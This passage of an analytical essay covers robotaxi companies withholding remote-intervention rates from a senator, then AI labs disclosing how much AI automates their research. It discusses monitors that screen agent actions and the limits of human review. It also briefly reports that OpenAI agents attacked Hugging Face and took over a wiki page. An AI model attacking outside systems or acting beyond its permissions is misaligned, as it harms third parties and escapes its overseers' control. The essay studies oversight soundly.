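| May Mobility | Changing rate, no standard measure, confidential information | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | None | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back |
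| Nuro | Security, privacy, proprietary information | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Trade secrets | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Trade secrets, figure "not material" | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | None | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

### What the companies did answer

The companies' disclosures about where their remote staff work roughly fit the theory. In his letter, Markey had called it critical that all remote staff work in the United States, so the companies knew which answer would look better. Six reported that all of theirs did. Silence from Waymo, the seventh, would have implied that some of its staff worked abroad, and it disclosed that about half are in the Philippines. Waymo also had little to gain from silence, because its chief safety officer had acknowledged the overseas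 staff at a Senate hearing the day after Markey sent the letters (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Waymo requires its staff in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driver's license. The other companies require a US license, except for a few people at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

Disclosure about delays was less complete. Waymo and May Mobility gave figures in their letters, and Nuro, Motional and Zoox gave theirs when Markey's staff asked again. Aurora and Tesla never did. Nobody has established what delay makes remote advice unsafe, so a company could not be sure whether 200 milliseconds would look good or bad. Markey's staff also asked again about interventions and got no figures, which suggests that the companies deliberately withheld them.

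Some answers were unflattering. Tesla disclosed that its staff can take direct control of a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets its US staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though it had never used the tool outside training. Both companies were more willing to reveal what remote staff can do than how often they do it.

Companies can also easily state where their remote operators are, whether they are licensed and whether they can steer the car. These facts are fairly easy to check, and rivals can learn almost nothing from them about how good the software is. An intervention rate is much more revealing, because a rival can multiply it by the length of a typical session to get the remote labor needed per mile.

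Waymo nevertheless revealed part of that calculation. It listed the ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but said in the same letter that about 70 agents are on duty at any time and that its fleet has more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Seventy agents on duty at all times supply about 42 million seconds of attention a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, which leaves 10.6 seconds per mile. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, the agents could handle at most one request about every 3 miles. Agents are presumably idle much of the time, which would make the true rate lower, but Waymo says that sessions typically last only seconds, which would make the maximum higher. An outsider can therefore rule out constant supervision, but can't infer much more from these figures.

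### Figures from before 2026

The intervention rate at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, became public under pressure. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits the month before, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, responded that the cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time.

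The two figures are compatible, though Vogt's sounds much smaller. A car averaging 10 miles an hour covers 2.5 miles in 15 minutes, and one 36-second session in that time is 4 percent of it. One such session every 5 miles is 2 percent. Cruise plainly had the number before the newspaper asked, a pattern Jung and Kwon associated with firms that hide what they know. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 for reasons that went well beyond remote assistance, but other companies may have concluded that publishing a rate leads to bad headlines.

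Waymo has faced a similar discrepancy. Markey's letter cites a 2021 Reuters article in which an anonymous former remote operator described intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements to California for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. Markey called the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The most likely explanation is that a disengagement meant switching off the self-driving system, while most remote help leaves it on.

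### Why nobody went first

The companies cannot claim that they lack data on remote assistance. Waymo categorizes requests by city, May Mobility regularly queries a database of its remote interactions, and the others describe logging or recording sessions. Proof does not look prohibitively expensive either, at least for Waymo, which paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance program in 2025. The audit included a visit of several days to one of the centers, and an auditor with that much access could presumably have confirmed a remote assistance rate as well.

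That makes proprietary cost a stronger candidate. Four companies besides Waymo raised it in some form. The offers of private briefings fit it too, since a company that fears only its rivals can safely share the information with a senator's staff in confidence. But proprietary cost may not be the whole explanation. Waymo described what competitors would learn but not what they would do with it, and none of the companies published an old rate, which should be much less useful to a rival. Motional came closest, disclosing that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. This shows that the software got better at avoiding obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

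May Mobility's complaint that there is no common definition is reasonable. Tesla's remote staff may unlock a door or reboot a system, and Waymo's may check whether a car is clean. Suppose a car asks for help 100 times in 1,000 miles. It resolves 70 requests itself, a person approves its plan in 20 cases, and a person changes the plan in the other 10. The company could truthfully report one intervention every 10, 33 or 100 miles, depending on what it counts. But Markey's question largely avoided this problem by asking for both the number of sessions and the share that changed the driving plan. A company with an excellent record could also publish its figure with its own definition. Differing definitions make the figures hard to compare, but they don't explain why all seven companies published nothing.

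The figure could also be ambiguous, because few interventions may mean either a capable car or thin supervision. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help as a precaution even when they could confidently proceed, so Waymo could lower its rate by programming them to ask less often, without improving their driving. More help does not always make the cars safer. Markey's staff cite a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent.

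The robotaxi companies' audience had a fairly clear view of remote help, whereas firms that are unsure what their audience wants may prefer not to disclose, as in the earlier model of customers who disagree. Markey treated frequent help as evidence that the cars are less autonomous than advertised, and the companies describe a falling rate as progress. Ambiguity about the rate therefore probably matters more to regulators deciding how to use it than to the companies deciding whether to publish it.

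There is also little sign that silence about remote help hurts a company's business. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, about six months after Markey published his findings. Rides depend on how many cars Waymo has and where it operates, so this does not prove that riders are indifferent to remote help. But riders had no rival's figure to compare, and any boycott over Waymo's missing figure must have been small if it went unnoticed in a record month.

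Disclosure did hurt Waymo, however. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, heard from three people after the Senate hearing who all felt that Waymo had been caught out. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Representative Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate. When Waymo disclosed its staffing, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the 70 agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, although Waymo had written that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. Markey's staff criticized Waymo because its delay was two-thirds longer for agents abroad, and May Mobility because its worst-case delay was half a second. Aurora and Tesla, which gave no delay figures, mostly received only a general complaint about incomplete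 answers. A company deciding whether to publish its intervention rate could see that giving specific numbers invites criticism of them.

The less riders care about intervention rates, the smaller the proprietary cost needed to keep companies silent. Suppose riders would pay 50 cents more per trip for the company with the lowest rate than for the one with the highest, with the others spread evenly between them. Under the earlier formula, even the best company stays silent if disclosure costs it at least half that range, or 25 cents a trip. At Waymo's 400,000 trips a week, this comes to about $5 million a year. The 50 cents is invented, but a company in what Waymo calls a highly contested global market could easily fear losing more than $5 million to better-informed rivals.

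Markey did draw the skeptical inference. His staff wrote that the refusals raise serious questions about all seven companies, and they were most suspicious of Tesla, whose staff can drive cars remotely and whose "Full Self-Driving" software for private cars still requires constant human supervision. But a company benefits from that inference only if it sets the company apart from the others. Markey had no basis for ranking the companies on this point because all seven gave the same refusal, and he had no power to set their prices.

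### What companies have to report

Compulsory reporting has produced comparable figures for some aspects of self-driving, but not for remote help. California used to require companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements. New rules, which Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026) dates to April 28, replace that count with a narrower measure of system failures that affect driving. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders had argued for the change because reporting routine deactivations that had no bearing on safety was burdensome. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles traveled among the data that companies must submit. The rules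 set training and licensing standards for remote staff, but the department's headline measures do not include how often those staff help.

A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates robotaxis as a passenger service. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded what companies must report, including trip-level reports of stoppages, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. Hubbard's count of rides comes from these filings. They also show that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, which the company would be unlikely to advertise.

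The figures that companies must report do not always become public. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, a page that tracks the filings, they may omit trip details or entire tables of numbers while the commission reviews confidentiality claims. In January 2026 Waymo claimed confidentiality for its data on stoppages, then decided after further review to disclose the data, while reserving the right to make the same claim about later reports. This is a reason for some caution about the companies' other confidentiality claims.

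At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires reports of certain crashes, and its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* seeks to renew that requirement. Waymo and Zoox both point out that they do not ask the agency to keep their written accounts of crashes confidential. This is a small voluntary disclosure, and the common reporting form makes the difference between companies visible. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the crash data. That count leaves out interventions on uneventful trips, so it cannot give a rate.

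On March 31 Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on a bill with "robust reporting requirements". Federal policy has moved slowly. In June NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary program on safety and transparency (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The first update of federal guidance since 2017 includes a request for public comment on remote assistance (Holland & Knight, 2026), but guidance would not oblige any company to publish its rate. A California bill would add requirements for remote assistants and data management (California Senate Committee on Transportation, *Autonomous vehicles*, 2026). None of the seven companies appears to have published an intervention rate since.

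An earlier bill, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would make companies report miles traveled, injuries and unplanned stoppages. Stoppages are easier to define than interventions, and other drivers can see them. But a car that asks for help early may avoid stopping, so a company could improve its stoppage figures by relying more on its remote staff.

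## Case report: AI laboratories publishing how far their research is automated

In 2026, seven self-driving companies would not tell a senator how often people step in. Later that year, OpenAI published a similar figure about its own research, and Anthropic published several others. Both companies were reporting on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. This is probably the clearest case so far of AI companies volunteering numbers that bear on human oversight, though most of the numbers measure how much work the AI does and very few measure how carefully anyone checks it.

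### The figures and their order

Anthropic published first, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and in a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain and thought the true effect in March was somewhat smaller than its staff estimated.

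OpenAI followed on September 6 with *Research acceleration* (2026). In mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

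Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). It covered how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

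The 80 percent and 26 percent figures describe the same company three months apart, and they differ mainly in what they count. If an engineer tells Claude exactly which function to write and Claude writes it, the code counts toward the 80 percent, but the task does not count toward the 26 percent.

### What "leads" means

The word comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) borrows its method from O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI split AI research into six kinds of activity and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5.

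| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions, joins the pieces |
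| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects, approves the output |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Only level 2 is defined as having a person review everything. Anthropic puts more than 90 percent of its work at level 3 or above, so less than a tenth can be at level 2. Staff may still read everything at levels 3 and 4, but readers can't tell from the rating whether they do. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do everything "leads" requires without understanding the work.

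Epoch AI describes its own ratings as "quite subjective". Anthropic's method uses Claude instead of a human rater, so the company's own product rates the company's use of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff did the work and how much AI contributed, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the level.

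About 64 percent of the work was rated "collaborates" and 26 percent "leads". If the rater wrongly gave a "leads" rating to one in ten tasks that should have been rated "collaborates", the true share for "leads" would be about 19 percent. Assuming Anthropic rated both months the same way, that error rate would have pushed February's "leads" figure above the reported 1 percent, unless Claude was then collaborating on less than a tenth of the work. So the rise is probably real, even if the level is uncertain.

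The share of research that an AI leads also doesn't show which tasks it leads. Claude could lead 26 percent of the research by monitoring training runs or by helping to decide which model to train next. An outsider worried about losing control of AI would find the second possibility far more alarming.

### What the figures leave out

If an engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 checking code before merging it, the eightfold increase in code would make that a full day's work at the same reading speed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck, and it has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is decent evidence for automated review, but Anthropic did not report alongside it what share of changes a person still reads.

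OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-hours per human hour measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the hours of agents that other agents launched. The figure is weak evidence of output, because an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. It does limit how much attention each agent-hour can get. A researcher who spent the entire day watching agents could give each agent-hour about 19 minutes on average, and one who set aside two hours could give it less than five.

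OpenAI's intervention figure is the closest equivalent to what the robotaxi companies withheld, but it is coarse. "One or more" interventions can mean anything from a one-line clarification to an afternoon spent rescuing the task. The figure covers only successes and leaves out sessions whose outcome was unclear. As with robotaxis, a lack of interventions may just reflect thin supervision. An intervention is also weak evidence of oversight, since a researcher may tell the agent to try again after a crash without reading any code.

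The 26 percent figure got more attention than the numbers that bear most directly on oversight. According to IT之家, a monitoring system checks the actions of Anthropic's agents before they take effect. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to people, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

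Whether reading 50 transcripts a week is enough depends on how well the software ranks them. An auditor could test the ranking by having people read a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the rest were serious. With 100,000 transcripts a week, that could still be as many as 1,000. Even so, Anthropic volunteered a number that shows how little of this checking people do.

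Remarks by staff suggest that people at both companies are reading less code themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who places Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption that they summarize as people managing only by exception. They also quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who thinks people were still reading the code about one model generation ago. These are two people's informal impressions, and a company could easily publish a number instead.

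### Metrics closer to oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed better numbers. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and it focuses on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap even if reviewers work as hard as before, because agents produce more that needs checking. Automation can also narrow it, for instance by freeing researchers' time or by leaving fuller logs than people do.

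Four of their metrics bear on the human side of this, and the companies have published rough relatives of each.

| Proposed metric | What it could reveal | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI shapes the choices that matter most | High-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write |
| Researchers' time | Whether people have time to check the work | OpenAI's agent running time per human workday |
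| Oversight retrospectives | Which defects got past review, and for how long | The third of Anthropic's past incident bugs that automated review would have caught |
| AI permission lists | What the company allows its AI systems to do | How often Anthropic's monitor blocks an agent |

The related measures are poor substitutes for a direct one. OpenAI measures planning by the volume of text, but an agent needs only one sentence to recommend training a larger model. The number of blocked actions depends on what the agents attempt as well as on what the company forbids.

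The work required explains some of the omissions. Chan and colleagues rate the retrospectives as the most work of the four, since someone has to trace each defect back through the reviews that missed it. They regard the other three as the most feasible places to start. A company that runs agents on its own systems must already have decided what they may do, so a permission list should take little work to compile. Security is a better reason for withholding the list, because it would also help an attacker.

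Chan and colleagues say that commercial sensitivity and individual privacy could justify showing some metrics only to auditors or key officials. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published industry totals, for high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts its controls, and the distribution of computing power and spending. Companies might well be franker in private, as in the earlier model of firms unsure what their audience wants. But unraveling depends on comparing firms, which an industry total prevents. If AI contributes to 10 percent of high-stakes decisions at one laboratory and 50 percent at another, a published average of 30 percent does not help the more cautious one, because only the regulator can tell them apart.

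### What outsiders could check

The companies measured themselves, so how far their figures can be trusted depends on how much scrutiny they get. Anthropic has received more scrutiny than any other laboratory, mostly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It rejected the report's argument, which relied on a staff survey that METR found too small, badly framed and too coarse in its answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a negative, presumably the reassuring answer, whereas a skeptic would have assumed the worst.

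Other critics had also asked for better data before the September figures came out. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned the fourfold estimate and called for credible internal measurements. Anthropic had written that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a productivity effect about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood's author guessed that researchers working about five times faster would be enough. A comment on Redwood Research's blog said that Anthropic's Jack Clark had named better data on this as one of his priorities for the year.

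Outsiders can also draw conclusions from a published figure that the company did not intend, even when the figure is heavily hedged. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, put the eightfold code figure into standard economic models, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Colleagues at METR disagreed with him, and his assumption about code quality is generous.

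The most detailed examination took place in the fall, when METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the rate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. These figures measure pace and don't show how much humans review the work, since a laboratory could double its speed with excellent review or none.

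In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the proprietary cost described in the earlier models, and Anthropic was more specific about it than the robotaxi companies were, because it said what rivals would do with the information. Publishing a verdict without the evidence can be a sensible compromise if readers trust the verifier and the evidence points one way, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot judge whether another reviewer would have reached the same verdict.

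One detail from the private material became public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. By Grossman's reasoning about apples, if a lower number would have reassured the public more, readers should take "less than two" to mean barely less than two, which would have been correct here. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

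The terms of these reviews matter as much as their findings. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a reader who knows that a company can veto reviews cannot tell whether it has vetoed others. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so Anthropic could not withhold material without risking that readers would find out.

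### Which developers have stayed silent

Google has published the easiest figure, the share of its new code that AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues list Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as each reporting at least 75 percent, and Chan and colleagues cite 50 percent for Google earlier in the year. Google does not appear to have published the share of its research that AI leads, the ratio of agent time to human time, or an intervention rate. Meta, xAI, Amazon and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published any comparable figures.

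Some of them have, however, worked with outside evaluators. METR names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as past partners in pilot risk assessments. A developer can therefore stay silent in public and still share some information with an evaluator. Not knowing how far its research is automated is a weak excuse for any developer of this size, since Epoch AI's task list is free and Anthropic's method needs only work records and a capable model.

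### Whether this is unraveling

This looks a little like the first steps toward wider disclosure. One company published, another followed with more detail, and the first then published more. OpenAI writes that it wants to "encourage a norm of public disclosure" and that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. Anthropic proposed that other developers measure and publish in the same way, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of its September release.

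In disclosure theory, though, a firm discloses because its audience would otherwise assume it is worse than it is. Neither company seems to have been under that pressure, and there are several other explanations for their disclosures.

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Its post that September declared the goal met, and OpenAI needed figures to support this claim.

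OpenAI was also answering for incidents involving its agents. In July they had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported the September figures alongside that attack and evidence, only days old, that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The wiki story can't have prompted the measurements, because OpenAI's charts go back to January and it had tracked experiments since 2025, but the story may have affected the timing or tone of their publication.

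Investors and customers are another likely audience. OpenAI reused the 3.1 figure in a business essay, *The work now within reach*, to illustrate how much more work becomes worth doing as AI improves. This use is advertising, and the figure may also attract recruits who want to work where the tools are best. But OpenAI also reported that successful agents usually needed human help, and that a security shutdown in July sharply cut the computing power for one kind of training. A company would be unlikely to volunteer either fact as advertising.

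Anthropic's motive may have more to do with policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay the same month calling for slower AI development, and evidence that AI is rapidly taking over AI research supports his case. OpenAI may sincerely want a legal duty to disclose, but the duty could also benefit it. A company that already tracks how much of its research is automated could comply easily, while rivals that publish nothing would have to start tracking it. A duty would also make companies that disclose less likely to be singled out for criticism, as Waymo was.

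These motives conflict because high automation pleases some audiences and alarms others, and this blocks unraveling. Suppose AI leads 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the research at four laboratories. If each percentage point earns a laboratory $2 from investors and costs it $1 from worried customers and regulators, the 40 percent laboratory publishes first and silence comes to indicate the least automation. If the worried audience costs it $3 a point instead, the order reverses and silence indicates the most automation. An outsider who doesn't know which audience has the larger effect cannot interpret silence. Meta's silence could mean that it is behind, or that it has automated more than it wants to admit.

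The figures are also hard to compare. Readers can't rank 3.1 agent-workdays against 26 percent, so neither company makes the other look bad, and neither figure can be used to estimate automation at companies that publish nothing. This would be fairly easy to fix, because OpenAI already sorts its agents' work by Epoch AI's task list and could rate the same tasks on Epoch AI's scale.

If unraveling were under way, the next step would be for OpenAI or Google to publish a "leads" figure using Anthropic's method, with no law requiring it. Meta and xAI would then have to explain why they had none, and some customer, evaluator or government would have to treat them worse for it. Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to keep publishing when the numbers looked bad. Anthropic's "leads" share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, and if flagged transcripts multiply while people still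 read 50 a week, the fraction they read will fall with every update. If either figure quietly disappeared, readers would have reason to suspect bad news.

Even then, the companies would be disclosing how much they automate, which reveals their oversight only indirectly. Unraveling on oversight would start with a laboratory that publishes the share of merged code that a person has read, or the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch. The most likely to go first is a slower-moving laboratory whose staff still read most of its code. Publishing would also show that it automates less than Anthropic and OpenAI do, which might displease its investors.
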